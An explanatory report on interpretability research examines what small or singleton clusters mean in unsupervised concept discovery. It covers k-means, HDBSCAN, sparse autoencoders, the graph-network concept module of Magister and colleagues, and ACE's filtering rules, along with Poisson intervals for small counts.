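# Rare concepts and cluster size in unsupervised concept discovery for neural networks

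## What a concept cluster is and why a small one raises doubt

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "zebra", by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training adjusts the network's internal weights over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. Because nobody writes the rules for the label, it is hard to tell how the network arrives at it. Concept discovery is a family of methods for understanding how a network produces its outputs. A researcher records the network's internal responses to many inputs, groups similar responses, and examines each group as a possible concept, such as stripes, a wheel or a ring of atoms in a molecule. Some groups contain hundreds of examples, but when a group contains only one or two, it is hard to know whether it reveals anything about the network or only something about the data or the grouping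 method.

### From "close together" to "learned"

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for one input. A layer with 500 units produces 500 numbers, so each input becomes a point in a space of 500 dimensions. Two inputs count as similar when their points are close together, and researchers often measure this with straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Two zebra photographs can be close together in a late layer even if almost all their pixels differ.

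There is decent evidence that images with close activations also look alike to people. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) compared distances between network activations with human judgements of how alike images look. The distances matched those judgements far better than older similarity formulas did, for several network designs, including networks trained without labels.

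The word "concept" is used loosely. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a concept as a vector that represents the activations of all the inputs relevant to it. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) adds that several data samples must share it. In this report, a concept is a pattern that several inputs share and that a network may represent internally. A cluster is a group of inputs, or parts of inputs, with similar activations, and it is usually used to represent a concept. A singleton cluster, which has exactly one member, fits this definition of a concept poorly because one example cannot show what it has in common with others.

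Treating a cluster as a learned concept requires an assumption, and Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) are unusually open about this in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*. They assume that inputs with the same features activate a layer in similar ways, and so they interpret a group of inputs with similar activations as a concept the layer has learned. But this inference reverses the assumption. Shared features may well produce similar activations, but so can other things. For example, two nearly identical pictures will produce nearly identical activations in almost any network, including one that has learned nothing.

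Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested a version of this worry on language models. They applied the same discovery method to trained models and to copies with random weights. The random copies served as a null model, a baseline that shows how much structure appears without learning. Another language model wrote a description of each feature, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings the scores for random and trained models were similar, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. Features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens (words or pieces of words), so some easily described groups come from regularities in the text itself. This is a reason for caution about clusters of any size, and a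 small cluster also has fewer members against which to check an interpretation.

### Testing known concepts and discovering unknown ones

The older approach starts from a concept a person already has in mind. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues describe one such method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To test whether stripes matter to the "zebra" label, a user collects a set of striped images, perhaps 30, and a set of random ones. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary becomes the "stripes" vector. The user nudges the activations of zebra photographs in that direction and counts the share whose zebra score rises. Even a random handful of images yields such a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and keep only concepts whose scores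 stay consistent.

This method tests only the concepts that somebody thinks of. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) point out that the list of possible concepts is endless and that people may pick the wrong ones. Their alternative, ACE, needs no concept labels. It cuts about 50 images of one class into segments at three levels of detail, clusters the segments by their activations, drops the outliers, and scores the remaining clusters with the method of Kim and colleagues. For basketball images, the highest-scoring concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. A person listing concepts to test might not have included jerseys, but the researchers found one in 48 of the 50 training images they checked.

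Unsupervised concept discovery finds candidate concepts from activations without anyone labelling concepts first. It is easy to scale and can find things nobody expected, but the groups it produces have no names. The survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) notes that some of them may make no sense to a person, and that somebody still has to label them by hand. The lack of names also makes a small group harder to judge. A researcher with a two-member cluster has two examples and no agreed meaning, so they can't simply look for more examples as they could when testing a concept defined beforehand, such as "stripes".

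### How the main methods form groups

K-means is the simplest clustering method. The user chooses the number of clusters, and the algorithm picks that many starting centres. It then assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the centres settle. Because every point must be assigned to a cluster, an unusual input either joins one it fits badly or ends up in a cluster by itself. The result also depends heavily on the starting centres, according to *Clustering*, a guide to the widely used software library scikit-learn. The choice of how many clusters to use is partly subjective. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) uses 1,000 for the activations of single tokens and 50 for activations summarising a whole input, numbers chosen after some experimenting.

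Density-based clustering finds crowded regions separated by emptier space, so the user doesn't have to set the number of clusters. It marks points in the emptier space as noise instead of assigning them to a cluster. Bäuerle and colleagues chose a method of this type, HDBSCAN, because they could not know in advance how many concepts a layer holds. HDBSCAN does require a minimum cluster size, which they left at the default of five, so it would not form a cluster with fewer than five members. An unusual input that k-means might put in a cluster by itself would therefore appear as noise in their results, even though the input and the network were the same.

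A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called latents, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers interpret a latent by looking at the group of inputs that activate it. These groups can overlap, since one photograph can activate both a "wheel" latent and a "snow" latent. The counterpart of cluster size is firing frequency, the share of inputs or tokens on which a latent is active. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which favours common patterns. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features and found that they recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features.

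*Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) treats k-means and sparse autoencoders as two versions of the same operation, which approximates each activation by a combination of concept vectors. K-means allows one vector per input, while a sparse autoencoder allows several. A thinly supported concept shows up differently in the two methods, but the problem of judging it remains in both.

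### Four explanations of a small cluster

A cluster with one or two members may be a method artefact, meaning that the method or its settings produced it and it matches no distinction that the network makes. The *Demo of HDBSCAN clustering algorithm* in scikit-learn shows how easily settings can produce artefacts. It generates 750 points from four groups, so the ground truth (independent knowledge of what is in the data) is available. HDBSCAN finds four clusters in these points when the minimum cluster size is five, but 90 when the minimum is three. At least 86 of the 90 are fragments with no separate group behind them, and the output does not mark them as fragments.

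A small cluster may instead come from the data rather than the clustering method. If the same photograph is in the collection twice, the two copies will have almost the same activations and will form a very tight pair. A corrupted file can land far from everything else and become a singleton. In both cases the method has worked correctly, and a different clustering algorithm might well return the same group, but the group still reflects an accident in how the data was collected.

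A small cluster is worth examining because it may represent a rare pattern that the network has learned and that matters to the task. Magister, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks*, suggest this reading for very small clusters in networks that process graphs, although they lacked the expert knowledge to confirm it for real molecules. Ghorbani and colleagues similarly reason that a segment that fits no cluster is either meaningless or an example of a concept that occurred too few times to form one. ACE removes the segment in either case, which is sensible for listing the main concepts of a class but doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether the segment was meaningless or came from a rare concept.

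Finally, the network may have learned a shortcut, a feature that it uses but that has no real connection to the task. In *Ensuring medical AI safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) describe skin-cancer data in which colourful band-aids appear mostly beside harmless lesions, so a network can come to associate a band-aid with a harmless diagnosis. Dismissing a shortcut as a method artefact would be a mistake, because the network will go on using it after the cluster has been discarded. Pahde and colleagues look for shortcuts among outliers in a network's behaviour, but they caution that an outlier can also be medically valid reasoning that the network rarely needs. They leave it to domain experts to decide which it is.

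The pictures themselves may help little, as an invented example shows. A network classifies photographs of mushrooms as edible or poisonous. A researcher clusters its activations for 5,000 photographs and finds a cluster of two. Both show a white mushroom with a ragged ring around its stem, lying on a green cloth, and the network has labelled both poisonous.

- K-means may have had too many clusters to fill and split the pair from a large group of white mushrooms. With other starting centres the two would rejoin it.
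- Someone may have uploaded one photograph twice, the second time slightly cropped.
- The ragged ring may mark a poisonous species that few people photograph, and the network may have learned to respond to it.
- One collector may use a green cloth for poisonous specimens only, and the network may have learned the cloth.

The researcher sees the same two thumbnails whichever explanation applies. Most people would probably name the ring because it looks like something a mushroom expert would care about, but that impression is not evidence about the network. The researcher would learn more from running the clustering again, comparing the two files, or editing out first the ring and then the cloth than from looking at the pictures again. The explanations can also overlap. Someone may have uploaded the same photograph twice, and the network may also have learned the cloth in it from pictures outside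 these 5,000.

### Three questions that cluster size runs together

People often treat a big cluster as a real concept and a small one as noise, which merges three questions: whether the pattern recurs in the data, whether the network uses it, and whether a person can say what it is. Ghorbani and colleagues partly separate these questions by asking that a concept be meaningful, coherent and important. Importance roughly corresponds to use, and meaningfulness to whether people can name the concept. Their list omits recurrence, which in practice the clustering step decides by dropping patterns that occur too rarely.

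A cluster's size is direct evidence of how often a pattern recurs. The relevant measure is support, the number of independent examples behind a concept, so five segments from one photograph do not count as five examples. Support bears on representativeness, the extent to which a concept stands for something that recurs rather than one odd case. A rare concept is a candidate with very little support in the data examined, which may be only a small part of the training data. For their larger networks, Bäuerle and colleagues generally examined 1% of 1.2 million training images, or about 12,000. A pattern present in 200 of the training images would appear in such a sample about twice, although the network had 200 images to learn it from.

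A large cluster does not establish that the network uses the pattern. Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, and ACE finds a coherent asphalt cluster, but the asphalt has little importance for the network's "police van" label. A feature can also occur in only a handful of inputs and decide the output in each of them. A network has more opportunities to learn frequent patterns during training, so cluster size is weak, indirect evidence of use. Changing the input or the activations and observing the output gives much better evidence.

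Cluster size also doesn't determine whether a person can name the pattern. More examples help because they rule out rival descriptions. A third mushroom with a ragged ring, photographed on bare soil, would count against the cloth as what the group has in common. But a large cluster can still be impossible to describe, and people can confidently misdescribe a pattern from one clear photograph. Bäuerle and colleagues asked eight machine-learning practitioners to title their image groups and got broadly matching answers, but they still warn that a concept on which people agree may not reflect what the network responds to.

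## Clusters of one and three in a graph neural network

Magister and colleagues suggested that very small clusters may be rare patterns a network has learned. They show three such clusters, each from a different dataset. Two have one member and the other has three. The creators of one dataset deliberately added irregularities to it, so its cluster can be compared with what they added. The other two clusters come from real data, which has no list of known patterns to check them against.

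### A network with the grouping built in

A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges. In the graph of a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. In the graph of an online discussion, the nodes are users, and an edge means that two of them interacted. A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers and updates it in each layer using the sum of messages from the node's direct neighbours. After one layer, a node's numbers depend on its direct neighbours, and after four layers they depend on everything within four steps. The final list is the node's embedding, the graph version of an activation. Nodes in similar surroundings tend to get similar embeddings. Each member of a cluster is a single node, so one molecule with a ring of six carbon atoms can supply six members.

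Most discovery methods group activations after the network has finished training. Magister and colleagues put the grouping inside the network, in a layer they first called the Concept Encoder Module and later the Concept Distillation Module. The network makes its prediction from this layer's output, so training shapes the clusters along with the rest of the network. This ties the clusters more closely to the network than running k-means after training would. But the last step of the grouping is a rounding rule, which can produce small clusters by itself.

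### How the module assigns a node to a cluster

The module turns a node's embedding into a string of ones and zeros, with one digit for each number in the embedding:

1. It raises *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of them all. This operation, the softmax, gives positive values that add up to 1.
2. It divides every value by the largest one, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The largest value is now almost exactly 1.
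3. It replaces every value of at least 0.5 with a 1 and every smaller value with a 0.

Two nodes share a cluster only if their strings match in every digit.

The sum from the first step cancels out in the second, which leaves a simple rule. Ignoring the tiny constant, a unit's value after the division is *e* raised to the power of (its number minus the node's largest number). That value reaches 0.5 when the gap between the two numbers is ln 2, or about 0.69. A unit therefore gets a 1 if its number is within 0.69 of the node's largest, and a 0 otherwise. Three invented nodes with three-unit embeddings show what can happen:

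| Node | Embedding | Values after the division | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.00, 1.35, −1.00 | 1.00, 0.52, 0.05 | 110 |
| B | 2.00, 1.28, −1.00 | 1.00, 0.49, 0.05 | 100 |
| C | 5.00, 4.40, −3.00 | 1.00, 0.55, 0.00 | 110 |

A and B differ by 0.07 in a single number but are in different clusters, while A and C, which are more than 60 times as far apart, share a cluster. If no other node has the code 100, B becomes a singleton even though it is very close to A. The classifier at the end of the network uses the values before rounding, here 0.52 and 0.49, so it may treat A and B almost identically.

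The division in the second step greatly increases the number of possible codes. Without it, the values add up to 1, so two of them can't both reach 0.5 unless both are exactly 0.5, and ten units would allow only about eleven codes. With it, any combination of ones is possible, which is why Magister and colleagues give a figure of up to 2<sup>m</sup> concepts for *m* units. Their worked example leaves the division out. It gives a node with the embedding 2.2 and 1.8 the values 0.5987 and 0.4013, and so the code 10. With the division, the values are 1 and 0.67 and the code is 11.

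A ten-unit code allows 1,023 possible clusters rather than 1,024, because the largest value always rounds to 1 and so the all-zero code can't occur. BA-Shapes, one of the test graphs, has a ten-unit code and only 700 nodes, so every node could have its own cluster.

Most nodes will share codes in practice, but a few members of a large group can easily end up with different ones. Suppose that 80 nodes have the same role in a graph and should share a code. Each has nine units besides its largest, and each of those units has a 1% chance of falling on the wrong side of the threshold, independently of the others. About 9% of the nodes, or seven of the 80, would then leave the main cluster. Most of the seven would differ from it in a single digit, which could be any of the nine, so they would mostly form clusters of one or two. This would happen less often if training pushes most values well away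 from 0.5, as it may. A researcher can check whether a particular singleton arose this way by looking at how close its values are to the threshold.

Magister and colleagues present the flexible number of clusters as an advantage because the user sets only an upper limit and the network can find the best number. But none of the three steps depends on how many nodes have a given code, so the procedure will return both rare patterns and fragments produced by rounding.

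### The three clusters

BA-Shapes consists of a random base graph of 300 nodes, 80 "houses" attached to it, and 70 extra random edges. Each house has five nodes: a top, two middle nodes and two bottom nodes. The graph neural network has to label each node as a top, a middle node, a bottom node or part of the base graph. Magister and colleagues show one cluster that contains a single house top. A random edge joins this top to the base graph, in addition to the edge that already attached the house.

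Mutagenicity is a dataset of real molecules, and the task is to predict which ones cause mutations in a bacterium. Earlier researchers had suggested that a good method should recover two patterns, a ring of atoms and a group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms. Magister and colleagues show a cluster of one, an atom whose surroundings lack the ring. They call it a rare concept because of the cluster's size and its contrast with the examples next to it.

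The three-member cluster comes from Reddit-Binary, a collection of Reddit discussions represented as graphs. Many of these graphs are star-shaped, with most users replying to one central user. The three users in the cluster are linked to the centre but also to other users, which the researchers tentatively attribute to activity in other threads. The researchers mention only one central user, node 45, so all three users may belong to the same discussion. If they do, the cluster is evidence of the pattern in only that discussion, and the pattern may not occur in any other.

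The pictures of these clusters are easy to misread. The paper represents each cluster by the five nodes closest to its centre, drawn with their surroundings. A singleton is its own centre, so the other four pictures in its row show nodes from other clusters. Magister and colleagues grey these out and explain why, but a reader who skims the figure may still see five examples of one concept. Even the paper's discussion relies on such a node when it notes that the second-closest example to the Mutagenicity singleton has a ring. That example is not in the cluster, so it can't show what the cluster means.

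The contrast with the grey examples is also weak evidence. In the BA-Shapes row, they do not match the singleton, which is what we would expect if the network had separated out a rare kind of house. But they also wouldn't match if rounding had split an unusual top from a large group of ordinary tops, because its nearest neighbours would then be ordinary tops.

### Is the BA-Shapes singleton a discovery?

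Magister and colleagues can say with some confidence what is unusual about this node, because the dataset's builders added the random edges themselves. A chemist looking at the Mutagenicity singleton has no comparable record to consult. Still, the record can only confirm that the random edge exists, not whether the network has learned anything about houses with such an edge.

The node's separate code shows that the network responded differently to an odd input, but a graph network can easily do this without having learned anything. An extra edge adds a message to the sum, so the embedding will generally change even if the network's weights are random. The code changes if that shift moves just one unit across the threshold.

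The task also gives the network little reason to learn this pattern. A house top keeps the label "top" whether or not a random edge touches it, so ideally the network would ignore the edge. However, the network may need a separate code to label such an oddly connected top correctly. The module lets a user overwrite a node's code and see how the prediction changes, which Magister and colleagues use to correct mistakes. They do not report trying this on the singleton, but giving it the code of an ordinary top would show whether the difference affects its predicted label.

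If the 70 random edges join pairs of nodes picked with equal chance, about seven of them should connect a house top to the base network, which would give around seven tops like the one in the picture. If the researchers clustered all 700 nodes, most of the other tops like it must have received different codes, so the cluster would not stand for "house tops with a random edge to the base". If they clustered only a test set with a fifth of the nodes, the expected number of such tops falls to between one and two, and a singleton is unsurprising. Looking up the codes of the remaining tops with such an edge would settle this, and it would take a few minutes because the data are artificial.

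Random edges are also common. Under the same assumption, about 63% of the houses have at least one random edge touching one of their nodes, so anyone who inspects a handful of small clusters of house nodes will probably see a random edge in some of them, whatever produced the clusters. The edge in this case joins the top itself to the base, which should be true of roughly one top in twelve, so coincidence is less likely but still possible.

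Large clusters contain random edges too. *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) had earlier grouped the nodes of BA-Shapes with k-means. Two of its examples from a cluster of bottom nodes had an extra random edge, and the paper said such edges "can be disregarded". The two papers share several authors and use the same artificial graph, but the earlier one treats a random edge as an impurity in a large cluster, while the later one treats it as what a small cluster represents. Either reading may be right for its own network. Choosing between them would require comparing how often random edges appear in small and large clusters.

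The pictures also show only two steps around a node, but the BA-Shapes network has four graph layers, so the node's embedding can depend on anything within four steps. Something three steps away could have given the node its unusual code, rather than the random edge visible in the picture.

Some evidence supports the researchers' reading. Magister and colleagues also found patterns with random edges in two other artificial datasets, BA-Community and Tree-Cycle. They found none in BA-Grid or Tree-Grid, and suggest that the random edges there may have fallen inside the less regular base graph. The recurrence makes it more plausible that these networks respond systematically to random edges, but it is weaker evidence than one code repeatedly picking out the same irregularity would be. I think the BA-Shapes singleton is a real irregularity in the data that the network's code reflects, but it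 is unproven that the network learned it.

### Real data and a surplus of small clusters

Magister and colleagues lacked the expert knowledge to confirm the rare patterns in either the discussions or the molecules, and they don't claim to have found new chemistry. The Mutagenicity singleton may also have a simpler explanation. The network receives each atom's chemical element as an input, so an element that is rare in the collection might give an atom its own code even if the arrangement around it is ordinary.

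Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *Subgraph Concept Networks*, count 4,337 molecules in Mutagenicity with about 30 atoms each, or roughly 131,000 nodes. Reddit-Binary has 2,000 discussions averaging 430 users, or about 859,000 nodes. Nodes far outnumber the possible codes here, unlike in BA-Shapes. If the researchers clustered every atom in Mutagenicity and the network used every ten-digit code, the average cluster would hold about 128 atoms. A cluster of one is therefore more striking here than among the 700 nodes of BA-Shapes, although a value near the threshold could still produce it.

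The displayed clusters are also a selection. In an appendix, Magister and colleagues report that many very small clusters formed on both real datasets, which they attribute to the less regular structure of real data. They therefore searched over code sizes to encourage fewer clusters. The final networks have 40 units in their earlier layers but only ten in the code, where 40 units would have allowed about a trillion clusters.

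The paper treats small clusters as a surplus to reduce in one place and as rare concepts in another, and it gives no rule for telling the two apart. The researchers chose the final settings by how well training converged and by test accuracy, neither of which shows whether a small cluster is meaningful. Shortening the code may have removed fragments, rare patterns or both. It is also a more drastic change than reducing the number of clusters in k-means, because the code is part of the network and changing its size means training a new network, which may respond to different things. The 0.5 threshold is easier to test, since a researcher can change it to 0.4 or 0.6 and regroup the same nodes without retraining.

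### Why the usual scores say little about a singleton

Magister and colleagues score their concepts on purity and completeness. Purity measures how alike the members of a cluster are, using graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes, such as adding or removing an edge, that turn one graph into another. The researchers take the example closest to the cluster's centre and calculate its edit distance to the next two closest. Zero is the best score and means the examples are identical.

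Purity is undefined for a cluster of one because it has no next two examples to compare with the first. Comparing the node with itself would give a perfect but meaningless score of zero, and comparing it with the greyed-out neighbours would measure its distance from other clusters. A cluster of three has just enough examples, and its score would cover all of them.

Another reason the published purity figures are uninformative about small clusters is that Magister and colleagues report the minimum score, which belongs to the purest cluster, to compare the best concepts each method found. A dataset can therefore have a near-perfect score even if only one of its clusters is close to pure. Magister and colleagues also leave out examples above a limit of 10 to 13 nodes, depending on the dataset, because graph edit distance takes a lot of computation.

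Completeness measures whether the concepts as a set contain enough information for the task. The researchers train a decision tree, a simple classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, to predict a node's label from its concept alone, and use the tree's accuracy as the completeness score. A singleton can change the number of correct predictions by at most one. In BA-Shapes, that is 0.14 percentage points if the score covers all 700 nodes, or 0.7 points if it covers a test set of 140. Often the score won't change at all. For example, if the unusual house top joined the cluster of ordinary tops, the tree would still correctly label it "top".

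The module scored up to about 12% higher on completeness than the k-means method. Magister and colleagues cite high completeness, along with the rare concepts, as a sign that their many clusters describe the data accurately. But the higher score does not show that the rare clusters are accurate, because they contain too few nodes to account for such a difference. The trees also received different inputs, with the whole concept code used for the module and only a cluster number for k-means.

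### What k-means showed on the same datasets

GCExplainer, the 2021 method, runs k-means on the embeddings of an ordinary graph network after training. Magister and colleagues used ten clusters for most of the artificial datasets and 30 for BA-Community, Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary. The 2022 paper notes that GCExplainer gave no indication of rare concepts. BA-Shapes has 700 nodes, so its ten clusters average 70 nodes each, and an unusual house top will probably join one of the large clusters. It will then be far from that cluster's centre and can be missing from the display, which shows only the five nodes nearest the centre.

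The way the researchers chose the number of clusters also worked against rare patterns. In BA-Shapes, completeness rose from 0.810 with five clusters to 0.964 with ten, then fell to 0.956 with 15, a drop of about one node in a test set of 140. In Reddit-Binary, completeness barely changed between 20 and 40 clusters, and they concluded that a higher number "merely splits the same concept into multiple clusters". That may be true of most of the extra clusters, but completeness would have changed just as little if one of them had isolated a real pattern with three members.

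Clustering can separate even common patterns poorly. BA-Community combines two graphs like BA-Shapes, and its 600 base nodes belong to only two of the eight classes. Magister and colleagues found that concepts from the base graph dominated the clusters, which limited completeness to 0.678 although the network was about 95% accurate on test data. The dataset contains 160 houses, but they were still hard to separate properly.

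When the researchers replaced k-means with a density-based method, or with one that merges points step by step, they tended to get small clusters of nodes from the same house instead of nodes with the same role in different houses. Neither method recovered any of the eight detailed house concepts on their checklist, while k-means recovered up to five from the unprocessed embeddings. A cluster of the five nodes in one house has five members, but its support is only one house. The researchers rejected such clusters because they explain only one place in the graph.

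These results do not show that the module detects rare concepts and k-means misses them. The 2022 comparison trained two networks for each dataset, one with the module and one without, and ran GCExplainer on the one without. The two networks may have learned different things. The paper's appendix also includes an exception in BA-Community, where both methods reveal random edges around a node. A cleaner comparison would run k-means and the rounding rule on the same embeddings and check how each clusters the unusual nodes.

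### The later versions

The module's published version does not settle the status of the three clusters. In *Concept Distillation in Graph Neural Networks*, Magister, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) give the module its present name and report completeness 4.8% higher and purity scores 36.5% lower on average. Their abstract describes the concepts as meaningful and does not mention rare ones. Better averages on these two measures can't confirm that a singleton is a concept, for the reasons above.

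The Subgraph Concept Network of 2026 extends the module to larger structures. It still computes a code for each node with the normalised softmax and uses ten units for Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary, so the rule can still split off a single node. It then divides each graph into a fixed number of parts, which the user must choose (ten for these two datasets), and forms further concepts from the parts and from whole graphs.

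During training, Magister and colleagues add a penalty when the network uses some parts much more than others, to stop it from putting every node into one part. This also discourages small groups, since a part that only a few unusual nodes occupy would raise the penalty. The penalty applies only to the parts of a graph, so the node codes can still produce singletons.

The new paper drops purity because graph edit distance is infeasible to compute on its larger structures. Its experiments measure accuracy, completeness and how the network uses its clusters, but none of these measurements shows whether a rare group recurs or has a meaning. The paper also describes concept-based explanations as extracting "repeated graph patterns". A cluster with one member would not fit that description, though the node codes can still produce such a cluster.

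## Counting the examples and setting a minimum cluster size

A cluster can have more members than independent examples. Five nodes can come from one house, and the same problem occurs in photographs and text, so a researcher has to choose what to count before calling a cluster small. The count also depends on the method's settings, which can turn a few stray points into a cluster or merge a rare pattern into a large one.

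### What counts as one example

Suppose a method cuts photographs into segments, and one photograph supplies 40 segments of grass. Their activations will be close together, so they may form a cluster of 40. But the cluster's support is one photograph, and without it the whole cluster would disappear. Members that would all disappear together are not independent, so they count as one example.

In text, one contract that repeats a phrase 300 times can supply 300 tokens. Even a count of documents can be too high, because 50 websites may carry copies of the same contract.

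The same counting problem arises in work on text that does not study network activations. *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale* (2022) describes a system that collects statements about cultures from the web. The system drops a cluster if more than two thirds of its sentences are the same, or if the sentences come from too few web domains.

*Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2023) clusters the activations of language models and considers only clusters with more than five different words. A cluster of 200 occurrences of "bank" would fail this test because it contains only one word. A cluster of six different words from the same paragraph would pass, although they come from one document. The right unit to count is therefore different words if the claim is that a concept is broader than a single word, and separate documents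 if the claim is that it recurs.

Researchers can easily report more than one count. A reader learns far more from "40 segments from eight photographs by two photographers" than from "cluster size 40".

### How ACE decides which clusters to keep

ACE, the method that finds concepts in the images of one class, has a filter that counts both segments and photographs. Ghorbani and colleagues describe the procedure in an appendix:

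1. Take 50 photographs of the class and cut each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. This gives 145 segments per photograph and 7,250 in total.
2. Group the segments into 25 clusters with k-means, so the average cluster has 290.
3. In each cluster, keep the 40 segments nearest the centre.
4. Remove "infrequent" clusters, whose segments come from only one or a few photographs, and "unpopular" clusters, which have very few members.

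The three segmentations of a photograph overlap, so one patch of lawn can appear in up to three segments. That patch can therefore add up to three members to a cluster, and a second patch in the same photograph can add more.

A cluster survives the last step if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Its segments come from more than half of the photographs, which means at least 26 of the 50.
- Its segments come from more than a quarter of the photographs (at least 13), and it has more than 50 segments.
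- It has more than 100 segments.

The paper describes the cut to 40 before the filter. If the filter counted only the segments left after the cut, no cluster could have more than 50, let alone 100, and only the first condition could apply. The published rule therefore makes sense only if size means the number of segments before the cut. The table shows both readings applied to invented clusters from photographs of police vans, with photographs counted before the cut in each case.

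| Invented cluster | Segments | Photographs | Size counted before the cut | Size counted after the cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asphalt | 320 | 46 | Kept | Kept |
| Police badge | 30 | 28 | Kept | Kept |
| Blue lights | 60 | 15 | Kept | Dropped |
| Roof ladder | 45 | 15 | Dropped | Dropped |
| Gravel | 110 | 2 | Kept | Dropped |
| Dog-unit emblem | 12 | 12 | Dropped | Dropped |
| Grass | 40 | 1 | Dropped | Dropped |

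Under the first reading, ACE keeps the gravel, which comes from two photographs, and drops the emblem, which comes from 12. Its third condition sets no minimum number of photographs, and one photograph supplies 145 segments, so a cluster from a single photograph could in principle meet it. Keeping such a cluster would defeat the rule's purpose of removing infrequent ones.

The instructions for the released *ACE* code (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019) do not settle which reading is right. Their example command sets a maximum of 50 images and a minimum of 30, but they do not explain the minimum. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) summarises the rule differently again, describing ACE as pruning by a single minimum value. "We used ACE's filter" is therefore too vague, and researchers should report the rule their software applied.

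The VCC method itself also starts with 25 clusters, but its minimum changes from layer to layer. It drops clusters with fewer than *Y* images, where

*Y* = −102 + 217 / (1 + *e*<sup>−0.0004*t*</sup>).

The minimum cluster size is about 17 for a layer with 500 segments, 28 for 1,000 and 89 for 5,000, and it levels off at 115. Varying the minimum this way makes sense for comparing layers with very different numbers of segments. But a cluster of 20 would be kept in a layer with 500 segments and discarded in one with 1,000, so someone comparing the two layers might wrongly conclude that the network had stopped representing the pattern.

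Ghorbani and colleagues designed their filter to find concepts that are common in a class. If grass appears in only one photograph of a police van, they consider it unrelated to the class and remove it. But the network may still have learned a concept that is rare in one class. Grass is common in photographs of cows, so a network trained on both classes has had plenty of opportunity to learn it.

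The filter also removes patterns that are not especially rare within the class. Suppose one in ten photographs of police vans shows a dog-unit emblem. ImageNet, which Ghorbani and colleagues used, has about 1,200 training images per class, so about 120 of the network's training images would show the emblem. But the chance that at least 13 of 50 randomly chosen photographs show it is about one in 1,000, so the emblem would almost never pass the filter unless it filled more than 100 segments.

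The next step of ACE, which scores each concept's importance, needs a minimum number of examples. Ghorbani and colleagues note that the score works well with 10 to 20 examples, so a cluster of three would probably be too small. The emblem's 12 segments would be enough, but the filter removes them before scoring. They also report that 50 photographs per class were sufficient, possibly because the concepts appear so often. The same number may not be enough for rare concepts.

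### What a count of one or three says about prevalence

A small count is a poor guide to how common a pattern is. If a pattern is rare and its examples are independent, the number of examples in a random sample roughly follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the probability of finding exactly *k* examples is

*e*<sup>−λ</sup> λ<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!

The expected number, λ, is the average count over many samples of the same size. An exact 95% interval for λ contains every value that does not make the observed count too unlikely. For a count of one, the lower end is about 0.03, the value at which the chance of finding one or more examples is 2.5%. The upper end is about 5.6, the value at which the chance of finding one or none is 2.5%.

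The last column of the table converts these intervals into numbers of training images, assuming a random 1% sample of 1.2 million images. Bäuerle and colleagues generally used a 1% sample for their larger networks.

| Examples in the sample | 95% interval for the expected number | Matching images in the full training set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 370 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 3 to 560 |
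| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 62 to 880 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 160 to 1,170 |
| 40 | 29 to 54 | 2,860 to 5,450 |

A singleton could therefore come from a pattern that occurs anywhere from three to more than 500 times in the training set. The upper end of the interval is about 220 times the lower end for a count of one, 14 times for a count of three, and less than twice for a count of 40. A pattern with a count of zero could still occur in a few hundred training images. Bäuerle and colleagues warn that their method can't find a concept that is absent from the input data, even if the network has learned it. In CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, they found a group of night images in the training set but not in the test set.

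Ranking small clusters by size is also nearly meaningless. If two patterns are equally common and the sample contains four examples between them, the examples will split three to one or four to none 62.5% of the time. A cluster of three is therefore hardly any evidence that its pattern is more common than the pattern in a cluster of one.

These intervals are based on the number of photographs, so the 40 segments of grass from one photograph belong in the row for one. Using the row for 40 would give a precise but badly wrong estimate. The intervals also assume that the cluster contains every example of the pattern in the sample. If k-means put two more photographs of the same emblem into a large cluster of badges, the count would be too low.

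Singletons also look more common than they are, because researchers usually notice them after they turn up rather than choosing the pattern beforehand. If there are 1,000 different oddities, each with an expected count of 0.02 in the sample, about 20 of them will appear exactly once. The interval for each of these 20 would start at about 0.025, so all 20 intervals would miss the true value. The researcher sees these 20 singletons and none of the 980 or so oddities that didn't appear. A count in fresh data avoids this problem because the researcher has already chosen the pattern.

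### How k-means creates or buries a small cluster

In k-means, whether a few unusual points get their own cluster depends largely on the number of clusters, *k*. The objective is to minimise the total squared distance between points and their centres, so an extra centre is best placed where it reduces this total most.

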